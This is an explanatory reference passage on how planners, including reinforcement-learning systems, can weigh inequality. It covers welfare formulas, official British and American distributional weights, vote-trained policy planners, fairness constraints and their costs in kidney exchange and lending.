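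Harsanyi's two coin tosses over incomes of 90 and 10 show the difference between the views more clearly. In the first, both people get 90 or both get 10. In the second, one person gets 90 and the other gets 10, and the coin decides who gets which. If a planner averages the sum of logarithms over heads and tails, both tosses score 6.80, so it has no reason to prefer the one that avoids inequality. The average generalized Gini score is 50 for the first toss and 26 for the second. A function like this can therefore penalize inequality itself without ever favoring levelling down, because all its weights are positive. A designer has to decide separately whether a gain can ever lower the score and whether a person's weight should depend on what others have.

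### Fair averages and average fairness

Most of these formulas now appear in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the planner receives a separate reward for each person or group at each step and a formula combines these rewards into one score. The designer must decide whether to apply the formula before or after averaging over random outcomes.

Suppose one policy gives two people either (90, 10) or (10, 90) with equal probability, and another always gives them (40, 40). If an outcome's score is the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, the first policy's average outcome, (50, 50), scores 7.82, while (40, 40) scores 7.38. But every actual run of the first policy scores 6.80. A planner therefore chooses the first policy if it scores the average outcome, but the second if it averages the scores. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-step problem with the same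 reversal, in which a lottery beats the sure option by log 25 to log 16 when scoring comes after averaging, but loses by log 9 to log 16 when scoring comes first.

Researchers disagree about whether to score each run and average the scores, or to average the outcomes and score the result. Fan and colleagues average the scores, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every run. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that only the score of the average outcome can guarantee fair treatment. Yet their main theorem shows that their method maximizes the average score. For a formula that penalizes inequality, the average score can never exceed the score of the average, and the coin example shows how far apart the two can be.

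*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful test, based on the period over which people feel the effects. Scoring the average makes sense if the same policy runs many times and people experience its average, but a patient who undergoes a treatment once gets only one outcome. A daily lottery for a convenient parking space evens out, but a lottery for a transplant does not. A tax planner's training runs are alternative histories of an economy, and each citizen lives through only one of them, so averaging incomes across runs before applying the formula would hide inequality that people would experience.

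Sometimes several periods matter at once, as in Mertens and colleagues' example of three workers who share three tasks with toxic exposure. The assignment with the lowest total dose keeps the most skilled worker on the most toxic task, at an expected 17.5 units a day. The penalty for a daily dose rises fastest at 25 units, so each day's dose is below that point. Over thirty days, however, the worker's dose reaches 525 units, above the corresponding monthly point of 400. Swapping that worker with the next most skilled reduces the first worker's monthly dose but exposes the second to 28 units on each day of the swap. Applying a formula to each day can therefore lead to a different schedule than applying one to each month. Kim and colleagues combine two of the levels, scoring each run for each person and then applying a second inequality-averse formula to the averages of those scores.

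### How a program learns such a score

When the formula applies to a whole run, the right action depends on what people have already received. Siddique, Li and Cao give an example in which two recipients have 10 and 0 so far, and the planner can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The smaller amount has a weight of 0.8 and the larger a weight of 0.2. If the planner counts only the new rewards, it chooses (5, 5), which scores 5, over (0, 10), which scores 2. If it also counts past rewards, it chooses (0, 10), because the final totals of (10, 10) score 10, while (15, 5) would score only 7.

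The usual solution is to include a running total for each recipient in what the program observes, and to make its reward at each step the change in the score of those totals. The changes add up to the score of the whole run, so ordinary training methods can then be used. Even so, Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best average Nash welfare in every case, under the standard assumption that certain problems have no fast solution. Such a method would also solve the hard problem of dividing indivisible items among people. Maximizing the Nash welfare of average rewards is much easier when there are few states and actions.

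Strong inequality aversion also makes learning slower. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among a few options of unknown quality. If each round serves a different person, the learner tries bad options on people in early rounds, and later learning cannot help those people. For ε above 2, the paper's guarantee becomes exponentially weaker unless the number of rounds exceeds a threshold. With ten options, the threshold is about 285 rounds at ε = 4 and about 2.6 million at ε = 10. These figures come from an upper bound on the loss, so a better method or proof might lower them.

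Putting inequality into the objective does not guarantee that training will reduce it. In an experiment on steering trained programs, Siddique and colleagues simulated a farm with four crops and treated each crop as a recipient. They compared a program trained for the total, the same program steered afterwards toward a generalized Gini score, and a program trained on that score from the start.

| | PPO: total | PPO: lowest crop | A2C: total | A2C: lowest crop |
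|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the total | 700 | 0.01 | 600 | 0.01 |
| Steered afterwards | 804 | 0.03 | 695 | 0.02 |
| Trained on generalized Gini | 483 | 52 | 614 | 0.00 |

Training on the Gini score with PPO reduced the total by 31 percent and raised the lowest crop from almost nothing to 52. With A2C, the same objective did not raise the lowest crop. Steering raised the total under both methods but left the lowest crop close to zero. In a simulation of two endangered species, however, the steered programs achieved the highest minimum populations. A designer therefore has to check each recipient's outcome as well as the formula.

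Low inequality alone doesn't show that a method works well. When Siddique, Li and Cao had programs gather three kinds of resource, two of the comparison methods gathered fairly equal amounts but little of each. One of their own methods gathered less equal amounts but had the highest generalized Gini score, because it gathered more.

### Inequality aversion that depends on the situation

Multiplying every income by the same number doesn't change the ranking under any of the rules in the table above. Anyone who follows one of these rules and prefers (50,000, 50,000) to (95,000, 25,000) must also prefer (100,000, 100,000) to (190,000, 50,000). Echenique and colleagues think a reasonable person might reverse the preference in the second case, since nobody there is poor. They propose social welfare functions in which inequality aversion depends on how well off the society is overall.

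The simplest example for incomes is to use the worst-off rule until everyone reaches a threshold, then the average. With a threshold of 40,000, this combined rule ranks the equal incomes higher in the first case and the unequal incomes higher in the second.

In medicine the dependence may go the other way. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but under emergency guidelines the goal is to save as many lives as possible. For example, New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic give priority to the patients whom a ventilator is most likely to save.

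A simple switch between two rules can lead to a contradiction. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator. It would raise the weaker patient's chance of survival from 10 to 20 percent, or the stronger patient's from 50 to 100 percent. The planner maximizes the average chance in a crisis, defined as welfare below 40 percent, and otherwise maximizes the lowest chance. If it treats the situation as a crisis, it helps the stronger patient, but welfare is then the average chance, 55 percent, which is not a crisis. If it treats the situation as normal, it helps the weaker patient, but welfare is then the lowest chance, 20 percent, which is a crisis.

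Echenique and colleagues remove the contradiction by requiring that the level of welfare used to choose the weights equal the level those weights produce. In one version, welfare v must satisfy

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum

which gives v = average / (1 + average − minimum). The lower welfare is, the more the average counts.

Suppose there are ventilators for half of a large group of patients, with the same survival chances as before. If 10 percent of the patients are of the weaker type, v is 0.456 when all the weaker patients are treated first and 0.441 when only stronger patients are treated, so the weaker patients have priority. If 30 percent are weaker, the values are 0.389 and 0.412 respectively, so the stronger patients have priority.

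A fixed rule that always gave the average and the minimum equal weight would also switch, but it would do so when the weaker share reached 25 percent, regardless of the supply of ventilators. Under the variable rule, the switching point depends on supply. It is 18.75 percent when there are ventilators for half the patients and 16.25 percent when there are ventilators for 30 percent.

The theory allows inequality aversion to either rise or fall with hardship. Echenique and colleagues also describe governments that gave more priority to the worst off in a crisis, such as Indonesia's, which directed scholarships to the poorest students after the 1997 financial crisis. A designer who makes inequality aversion depend on the situation therefore has to decide whether hardship should increase or decrease it.

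## Deciding how much inequality should count

The isoelastic sum is incomplete until someone sets ε, the inequality aversion. A designer can ask people how much waste they would accept in a transfer from rich to poor, or take a number from government guidance. Researchers can also infer ε from past policy decisions, although this doesn't show whether those decisions were right. Another approach needs no number, because people vote on rules that a planner proposes. These methods measure different things, so their results may differ.

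### The leaky bucket

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun asked readers to imagine carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. Some of it is lost on the way, because transfers cost money to run and may lead people to work less. Okun asked how much could leak before the transfer stopped being worthwhile.

Under the isoelastic sum, the answer depends on ε and on the gap between the two incomes. If the richer person has k times the income of the poorer, an extra unit for the poorer person counts k^ε times as much. A small transfer then raises the score as long as the share lost is below

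1 − 1/k^ε

| ε | Richer person has 2 times as much | 5 times as much | 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 55% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 1.3 | 59% | 88% | 95% |
| 1.4 | 62% | 89% | 96% |
| 2 | 75% | 96% | 99% |

These limits apply to small transfers. A planner would tolerate a smaller percentage loss on large ones, because the income gap narrows as money is transferred. With incomes of (60, 30) and ε at 1, the planner would accept a loss of almost half on the first unit. If the planner takes 15 from the richer person, the poorer person must receive at least 10, so the largest acceptable loss is one third.

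The formula also works in reverse, so a designer can convert survey answers into values of ε. Someone who would accept a loss of up to 50 percent when one person has twice as much as the other has an ε of 1. The same answer for a tenfold gap implies an ε of only 0.3. No single ε fits a person who gives both answers, so the isoelastic sum does not describe their view. A generalized Gini function with weights of two thirds and one third would fit both answers, because its limit is 50 percent whatever the gap. Asking about several gaps can therefore help a designer choose the formula as well as its parameters.

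Equality times productivity is an extreme choice of score because it gives the richest person zero weight. Taking money from that person never lowers the score, even if none of the money reaches anyone else. A designer who would not accept that loss has a reason to choose another score.

The answers are hard to interpret because they also reflect views unrelated to inequality. A respondent may refuse a transfer because they think the richer person earned the money, or because they distrust whoever would carry out the transfer. Either reason lowers the estimate of ε.

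### Official weights in Britain

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, gives a formula for weighting gains and losses:

weight of a group = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, since one person can live better than a family of four on the same income. A group with half the national median income then has a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median has 0.41.

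Suppose a project costs households on the median income £1.5 million and brings £1 million in benefits to households on half that income. The project loses £0.5 million without distributional weights and gains £0.96 million with them. The Green Book allows analysts to use weights but does not require them in every appraisal, and anyone who presents a weighted estimate must also show the unweighted one. Ministers or officials then make a judgment that also considers risks and benefits without a money value. A planner that maximizes a single score leaves no room for this later judgment, so its designer has to choose between the two estimates in advance.

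HM Treasury describes the 1.3 as an estimate of how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises, based on a review of international evidence. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a corresponding figure of 1.0 when comparing the present with the future, though it lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The 1.3 comes from Richard Layard and colleagues, who compared people's incomes with their answers in happiness surveys. The British guidance thus has a milder form of the inconsistency that Stanton found in climate models. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, using 1.3 in both places would add 0.6 percentage points to the yearly discount rate.

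An estimate of this kind measures only how much money benefits the person who receives it. Someone who holds the priority view would want weights that fall faster with income than the official ones, because they would give extra weight to helping the worse off, beyond the fact that an extra dollar benefits richer people less.

The exact value of ε often matters less than the dispute about it suggests. The Green Book tells analysts to calculate switching values, the values at which an assumption would change the decision. For the three pairs of incomes at the start of this reference, the isoelastic planner chooses (90, 10) when ε is below about 0.3, (60, 30) when it is between 0.3 and 2, and (40, 40) when it is above 2. All the British figures lead to (60, 30). A designer who finds a switching value between 1 and 1.5 has more reason to worry about the estimate of ε.

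### The American weights and their withdrawal

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on analyzing the costs and benefits of regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB asked agencies to describe distributional effects separately, as Sidley's *New Circular A-4* (2023) explains. In a new version issued in November 2023, OMB suggested income weights but did not require them. The weights used the British formula with an exponent of 1.4, which OMB obtained by averaging different estimates.

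In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not…*, Viscusi (2024) worked out what the formula implied, using a median household income of $75,000.

| Household income | Weight | Weighted value of a house worth one year's income |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 | $116,400 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | $75,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | $50,600 |
| $400,000 | 0.10 | $38,400 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.03 | $27,000 |

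Viscusi argues that the weights would make protection against floods and fires a wasteful way to help poor households. With them, an agency could justify spending up to $116,400 to save a house worth $25,000. If it paid the owner $70,700 instead, the owner would be $45,700 better off than with the house, and those bearing the cost would save the same amount. This is a good argument against such protection if someone will actually make the payment, but an agency that can build flood defenses may not be able to send people money, and then it does not have that option.

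The weights also imply an answer to Okun's question. Viscusi calculates that they would justify taking a dollar from a household with $1 million if three cents reached a household at the median. Viscusi considers this extreme, and points out that the same administration had promised not to raise income taxes on households below $400,000, while its weights reduced the value of a dollar at that income by about 90 percent. But the promise may reflect what voters will accept, so the mismatch does not show which figure was wrong.

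The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends such weights, arguing that they make a dollar of measured impact represent the same amount of welfare whatever a person's income. Viscusi replies that this assumes, among other things, that everyone has the same utility curve and that society's welfare is the sum of individual utilities. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter that opposed the weights but supported reporting who gains and loses. OMB kept the weights in the final version but exempted risks to life, which account for the largest share of the benefits of federal regulation, so an agency that adopted the weights would still have left much of its total unweighted.

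The 2023 version lasted little more than a year. On January 31, 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the version of September 17, 2003. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) reports that the administration withdrew the changes almost immediately. The same weights had appeared in Circular A-94, which covers federal programs more generally. On April 8, 2025, OMB director Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked that circular's version too and reinstated the 1992 version.

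American agencies therefore again describe distributional effects separately, without income weights. In many cases they also no longer compare full benefits with full costs. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, explain that the 1993 order requiring benefits to justify costs is still in force, but that newer policies have changed how it works. The January 2025 order requires agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs with savings from repeals, so benefits are largely irrelevant to that test. An October 2025 OMB memo shortened the review of deregulatory rules to 28 days, or 14 for rules considered plainly unlawful. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency declined to put a money value on the health benefits of a rule on gas turbine emissions.

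A planner that copied its objective from American guidance would have changed its treatment of inequality twice in less than two years, though the evidence on how much money is worth to rich and poor people had hardly changed. Official weights reflect a political decision as well as an estimate, so a designer who adopts them should say which version they used and why.

### Letting people vote on the rule

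In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes instead of choosing a value for ε.

Their experiments used an investment game for four players. At the start of each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and each of the other three received the same smaller amount, or also 10. Everyone chose how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and a rule divided it among the players. Koster and colleagues began with three rules:

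- Equal sharing gives everyone the same payout ("strict egalitarian").
- Proportional returns give each player 1.6 times their own contribution ("libertarian").
- Endowment-relative returns depend on the fraction of their coins that each player contributed ("liberal egalitarian").

Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows.

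| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each poorer player | Final coins, richer and poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 and 6.8 |
| Proportional returns | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 and 6.4 |
| Endowment-relative returns | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 and 7.8 |

Endowment-relative returns produce the most equal result here, but they give the richer player little reason to contribute. If the others contribute everything, the richer player ends the round with 10 coins by contributing nothing and 8.8 by contributing everything. Equal sharing discourages everyone, because each coin returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

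In the first experiment, 756 people played under these incentives and responded to them. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under equal sharing and rose under proportional returns. When endowments were unequal, endowment-relative returns led the poorer players to contribute quickly, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat. The richer player also contributed less when the others had less. To be popular, a rule would have to keep that player contributing without giving most of the fund back to them.

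### How the planner learned to win votes

Koster and colleagues used records of earlier games to train neural networks that imitated human players, because training the planner directly on people would have taken too long and cost too much. The planner received each player's endowment and contribution in the current round and divided the fund. The simulated players then voted between its rule and a rival, and training adjusted the planner to win more votes over about ten million simulated games.

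They chose endowment-relative returns as the rival. This rule had been the hardest to beat in simulated elections among a family of rules that included mixtures of the three.

In the second experiment, 2,508 new participants played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under one of the three original rules, then voted on which to play again for money. The chance of playing under a rule equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

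| Rival rule | Votes for the planner's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 66.2% |
| Proportional returns | 60.8% |
| Endowment-relative returns, all groups | 54.5% |
| – equal endowments | 64.5% |
| – poorer players had 6 or 8 coins | 54.5% |
| – most unequal endowments | 47.4% |

The planner's rule broadly returned coins to players based on the share of their starting coins they contributed, except that players who contributed less than about half got almost nothing back. The rule therefore helped players who started with little, but only if they contributed, and it punished rich players who held back.

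The planner's rule won by the most when everyone started with 10 coins. In that case, endowment-relative returns are identical to proportional returns and there is no initial inequality to correct, so the rule's advantage must have come from something else, most likely its penalty for low contributions. At the highest inequality, where redistribution mattered most, the rule had no reliable advantage over endowment-relative returns. The votes are therefore good evidence that people liked a rule that combined redistribution with penalties, but weak evidence that they wanted more redistribution than the endowment-relative rule already provided.

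Koster and colleagues also compared the planner with human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund among simulated players, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Another 244 people played under both a referee and the planner, with endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), and 62.4 percent voted for the planner. The referees were less willing than the planner to give the richer player a low payout, and they gave too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had. Unlike the planner, the referees could remember earlier rounds, but they had far less practice at the task. The participants did not know who was dividing the fund, and might have preferred a person if they had known.

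### What the votes measured

In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their own payout from the fund divided by their endowment. Koster and colleagues built this into the simulated voters, who ignored what anyone else received. None of the votes was about equality itself, and the planner had no term for the Gini coefficient or the lowest income, so the fairly equal outcomes were a result of winning votes.

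The choice of predictor still favored the poorer players. One extra coin adds 0.5 to the relative payout of a player who started with 2 coins, and 0.1 to that of a player who started with 10. If both are undecided between two rules, the extra coin therefore raises the chance of winning the poorer player's vote by five times as much. These weights resemble those under the sum of logarithms, but they depend on what players started with, so a player who began with 2 coins would keep the larger weight even after ending up ahead of everyone.

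Votes also don't show how much people care. If a change gives three players one coin each and takes ten from the fourth, it can win three votes to one even though the total falls by seven. A designer can't derive a value of ε from such a result, and would probably have to hold another vote to apply the preference where people have different incomes and different ways to respond.

The experiment assigned endowments at random, so players had no reason to think that the person with 10 coins had earned them. This may have made redistribution more acceptable than it would be for wages. The participants were online workers in Britain and the United States who learned each rule by playing under it. They might have voted differently if they had only read descriptions of the rules.

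### When the majority is wrong

Training a planner to win votes can lead it to sacrifice a minority. Koster and colleagues argue that the problem is less acute in their game because poorer players outnumber richer ones, as in real income distributions. They accept that the method could favor a majority in other uses, and suggest adding protections to the objective, much as constitutions protect minorities.

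The reply works for a minority that is rich and can withhold its contribution. In a separate experiment, a rule that neglected the richer player lost the vote partly because that player stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. A poor or disabled minority may have nothing to withhold. Every group in these experiments had one player with 10 coins and three with the same amount or less, so the results do not show how the planner would treat one poor player among three rich ones. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to design policies that elected representatives could consider, and reject government by AI.

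### Learning from votes with fewer assumptions

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removes two of the assumptions. Its planner can train without a strong rival, and its simulated voters do not have to care only about their own relative payouts.

The method starts with a random rule. Groups of people play two games under that rule and vote for the one they preferred. The games differ only in how people happened to play, so their votes depend on which results they like. The program fits one model to the contributions and another to the votes. The voting model takes in the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players, so it can pick up a concern for others if the votes reflect one. The planner then competes for simulated votes against copies of itself, and new groups play under the improved rule. Repeating the cycle matters because people change their behavior when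 the rule changes, and models fitted to early groups predicted later groups less well.

After seven cycles with 1,656 people, the planner had found a rule much like the earlier one, with a similar threshold for contributions, using about a quarter as many games. The rule won 54.3 percent of the votes against endowment-relative returns, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Both this rule and endowment-relative returns combined high output with low inequality about equally well, so again the small lead in votes is not evidence of a demand for more equality. Because two methods with different voting models reached similar rules, it is less likely that the first result depended on the relative-payout assumption.

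Balaguer and colleagues note that their method has the weaknesses of voting, including domination by a majority. It also requires people to live under unfinished rules while the planner learns, which is acceptable in a game for small stakes but could do serious harm in a tax or benefit system. They suggest restricting the possible rules, but someone then has to decide before any vote which outcomes the planner may not impose on anyone.

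## Setting limits on inequality instead of scoring it

A planner can maximize a total subject to a minimum for each person, a cap on the gap between people, or a rule that groups receive equal treatment, such as loans at the same rate. The designer then chooses where to set the limit instead of choosing ε. That choice also implies how much one person's gain counts relative to another's, which we can calculate in simple cases.

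### A floor and its shadow price

Suppose Carla and Dev share a machine for 100 hours. Carla produces 3 units an hour with it, Dev produces 1, and each keeps what they make. A planner that maximizes total output gives Carla every hour, for a total of 300 units. If a rule guarantees Dev at least 20 units, he needs 20 hours. Carla produces 240 units in the other 80, and the total falls to 260. The share of the largest possible total that the planner gives up to satisfy the rule is called the price of fairness. Here it is 40 out of 300, or about 13 percent.

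Raising the floor from 20 to 21 moves one more hour to Dev. Carla loses 3 units and Dev gains 1, so the total falls by 2. This is the floor's shadow price. In larger problems, the usual way to find it is with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that turns the limit into part of the score. With C and D for the two outputs, the score becomes

C + D + λ(D − 20)

At λ = 2, this is C + 3D − 40. The 40 is the same for every option, so the floor acts like welfare weights of 3 on Dev's output and 1 on Carla's.

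Capping the gap between Carla and Dev changes both weights. If Carla may have at most 220 units more than Dev, the planner again chooses 240 and 20. Loosening the cap by one unit would raise the total by half a unit, so the cap acts like a weight of 0.5 for Carla and 1.5 for Dev, which is still a ratio of 3.

A designer can compare this ratio with the figures in the last section. At outputs of 240 and 20, a ratio of 3 corresponds to an ε of about 0.44. A planner using the British figure of 1.3 would give Dev about 56 hours, so a floor of 20 hours is low by comparison.

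Hu and Chen (2019) prove in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that for any set of decisions by a trained classifier (a program that sorts people into accepted and rejected), some set of welfare weights makes those decisions optimal. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their gain from acceptance, as with Negishi weights. Because such weights exist for any set of decisions, they can't show that a limit is fair, but a designer can use them to see the assumptions behind it.

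### When a limit and a weight lead to different choices

A weight of 3 does not quite reproduce the floor in this example. An hour then adds 3 to the score whoever gets it, so every division scores the same as 80 and 20. The planner gives Carla all the hours at a weight of 2.9 and Dev all of them at 3.1.

A floor and a weight match exactly if each extra hour adds less output than the one before. Suppose Carla produces 30 times the square root of her hours, and Dev 10 times the square root of his. A floor of 60 units for Dev then gives him 36 hours and Carla 64. With no floor, a weight of 2.25 on Dev's output makes that same division the only optimal one.

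Even here, the shadow price holds only near the current limit. At a floor of 60 it is 1.25, so at that rate, raising the floor to 80 would lower the total by 25 units. The total actually falls by 40, because each further hour comes from a more productive part of Carla's time. Hu and Chen derive the same asymmetry for classifiers, where tightening a limit can lose more than its shadow price implies and loosening it can gain less.

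A limit may also have no effect. In the square-root version, a planner that maximizes the total already gives Dev 10 hours, which produce about 32 units. So a floor of 20 units changes nothing, and its shadow price is zero. A weight of 3 would still move 40 more hours to him.

The difference between a floor and a weight matters most when conditions change after the designer has fixed the rule. If output per hour is again constant and Carla's rises from 3 to 5, the floor still secures 20 units for Dev, at a shadow price of 4, while a planner with a weight of 3 now gives him nothing. If Carla's output falls to 2 instead, the weighted planner gives Dev all the hours. The floor fixes the amount Dev gets, however much that reduces total output, whereas the weight fixes how much total output the planner will give up for each unit Dev gets, so his amount varies.

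A weighted planner always has a best option, but a limit can become impossible to meet. Suppose Dev falls ill and can use the machine for only 10 hours. No allocation satisfies the floor of 20, so the optimizer has no solution. The planner can still satisfy the cap of 220 on the gap, but only by wasting machine time. Dev produces 10, so Carla may produce no more than 230, and about 13 hours go unused. The cap therefore requires levelling down, because it reduces the total from a possible 280 to 240 without making Dev any better off.

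A planner with a limit can choose some options that a planner with fixed weights cannot. Suppose the only possible incomes for two people are (90, 10), (58, 25) and (40, 40). A planner that maximizes the total with nobody below 25 chooses (58, 25). No pair of fixed weights leads to that choice. Once the weight on the poorer person exceeds 1.67 times the weight on the richer one, the planner switches straight from (90, 10) to (40, 40). This happens because the set of options is not convex, meaning that a mixture of two options need not itself be an option. A coin toss between (90, 10) and (40, 40) would average (65, 25), which is better than (58, 25), but the poorer person would still get 10 half the time.

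Because training a neural network is usually a non-convex problem, *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning, recommends solving the constrained problem directly instead of adding a fixed penalty for breaking the limit. One way is to raise the multiplier during training while the program breaks the limit and lower it while there is room to spare. Researchers have used such methods for fairness across 100 subgroups and for safety thresholds in language models. These methods can still work poorly in problems like the original one with Carla and Dev. If the planner re-optimized at every step, the multiplier would hover around 2 and the hours would switch back and forth between the two people, so Dev would get his 20 units only on average.

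### How high the price of fairness can be

In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis calculated the largest share of the total that can be lost by choosing a fair allocation. They studied two rules that choose the whole allocation. Proportional fairness picks the allocation for which people's percentage gains and losses from switching to any other would add up to zero or less. In convex problems, this is the allocation with the highest sum of the logarithms of people's results. The other, a version of the worst-off rule, divides each person's result by the most that person could get, then raises the lowest of these ratios as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

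The main bounds assume that the set of achievable results is convex and bounded, and that everyone has the same maximum. For n people, the price is then at most

- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for the worst-off rule

Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, later found the exact worst case for proportional fairness, which is slightly lower unless n is a square number.

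| People | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact worst case | Worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

Losses this large can occur in ordinary problems. Suppose five streams of data share a line of three links, each with a capacity of 1. Three streams use one link each, and two streams need all three. The highest possible total is 3, which leaves nothing for the long streams. The worst-off rule gives every stream a third, for a total of 1.67, which is 44 percent lower. The total falls this much because each unit given to a long stream takes a unit from each of the three short ones.

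These figures depend on their assumptions. Carla and Dev have different maximums, 300 and 100 units. Both rules give them 50 hours each, which loses 33 percent of the highest possible total. The looser bounds for unequal maximums allow losses of up to 45 percent under proportional fairness and 41 percent under the worst-off rule. But a worst-off rule that compared units of output, without dividing by each person's maximum, would give Carla and Dev 75 units each. That would lose half the total, more than the 41 percent bound, which doesn't cover this version of the rule. Cao and colleagues show that the possible loss is greatest when one person's maximum is far above everyone else's.

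If the set of achievable outcomes isn't convex, there is no useful upper limit on the share of the total lost by splitting equally, even with two people. Suppose the planner can either give everything to one person, who gets 1, or split it so that each gets 0.01. Splitting reduces the total from 1 to 0.02, a loss of 98 percent.

### Prices in kidney exchange

Studies of kidney exchange have found that fairness requirements reduce the total by much less. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and a program searches for the swaps that allow the most transplants. Highly sensitized patients, who are incompatible with most donors, are hard to match, so maximizing transplants tends to leave them out. According to *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017), their median wait is three times as long as that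 of less sensitized patients.

The paper proves that, in a theoretical model, giving hard-to-match patients priority reduces the total number of transplants only slightly, with or without chains, in which one donation sets off a series of others. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) reports that in theory this loss eventually falls to zero as chains are added. A likely reason is that a large pool offers many sets of swaps with the same number of transplants, so the program can often choose one that includes more hard-to-match patients.

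Newer studies also find small losses from fairness rules. In simulations, *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) found a "relatively low" loss from a rule that protects patients with a particular characteristic. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) reports significant gains in fairness between individual patients for small losses in the number matched. These results come from models and simulations, and they count every transplant equally. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) warns that priority for highly sensitized patients can disadvantage patients who cannot wait. If a patient died who would otherwise have lived, but the number of transplants stayed the same, the measured loss would be zero.

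### Equal lending that lowers credit scores

A limit can also hurt the group it is supposed to protect. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that uses credit scores to decide whom to lend to. In the simulation, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank can expect a profit only when that chance is above 80 percent. A bank that simply maximizes profit therefore refuses some people who could expect to gain from a loan, but the loans it makes raise scores on average.

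Liu and colleagues then required the bank to lend to Black and white applicants at the same rate, in a simulation based on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. Black applicants were 18 percent of the population and had lower scores on average. The bank could equalize the rates by lending less to white applicants or more to Black applicants. Because the white group was much larger, cutting its profitable loans would have cost the bank more than making bad loans to Black applicants. The bank made so many of these bad loans that the Black group's average score fell.

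A different rule, equal opportunity, requires equal lending rates only among people who would repay. Under this rule, the Black group's average score changed about as much as under profit maximization. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and neither rule lowered the group's average.

The result depends on Liu and colleagues' choice of 75 and 150 points, and on their model's assumption that being refused a loan does no harm on average. They also show that equal rates are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay. The simulation is therefore good evidence that equal lending can backfire, but not that it usually does. Replacing the strict rule with a penalty does not remove the problem, because a larger penalty moves the bank closer to the strict rule.

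One proposal is to swap the objective and the limit, so that the bank maximizes the improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. This requires a model of how loans affect scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that doesn't need such a model but does need data on how people fared after earlier decisions.

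Later effects can also favor a limit on inequality. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a model in which equal hiring rates in a temporary job market lead to lasting equality in the permanent one. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) studies a cap on the gap between two groups' average scores. In a single round, the cap often lowers the total, but over the long term, policies that concentrate on raising scores can meet it with a provably small loss.

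### Stricter limits that leave both groups worse off

Hu and Chen found that a limit can do harm immediately. They trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, and counted every positive decision as a benefit. As they gradually tightened a limit on how closely the classifier's scores could be related to sex, the share of positive decisions rose and fell irregularly. At some points, a stricter limit left both women and men with fewer positive decisions. In some ranges, the classifier's own measure of error got worse although nobody's decision changed.

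Their limit applied to scores, not directly to decisions. This probably explains some of the irregularity, though they argue that many similar limits would behave the same way. Counting every positive decision as a benefit is also questionable. In the lending model, a loan that the borrower is likely to default on does harm, so fewer positive decisions might have been an improvement. A designer has to decide what counts as a benefit before checking whether a limit has backfired.

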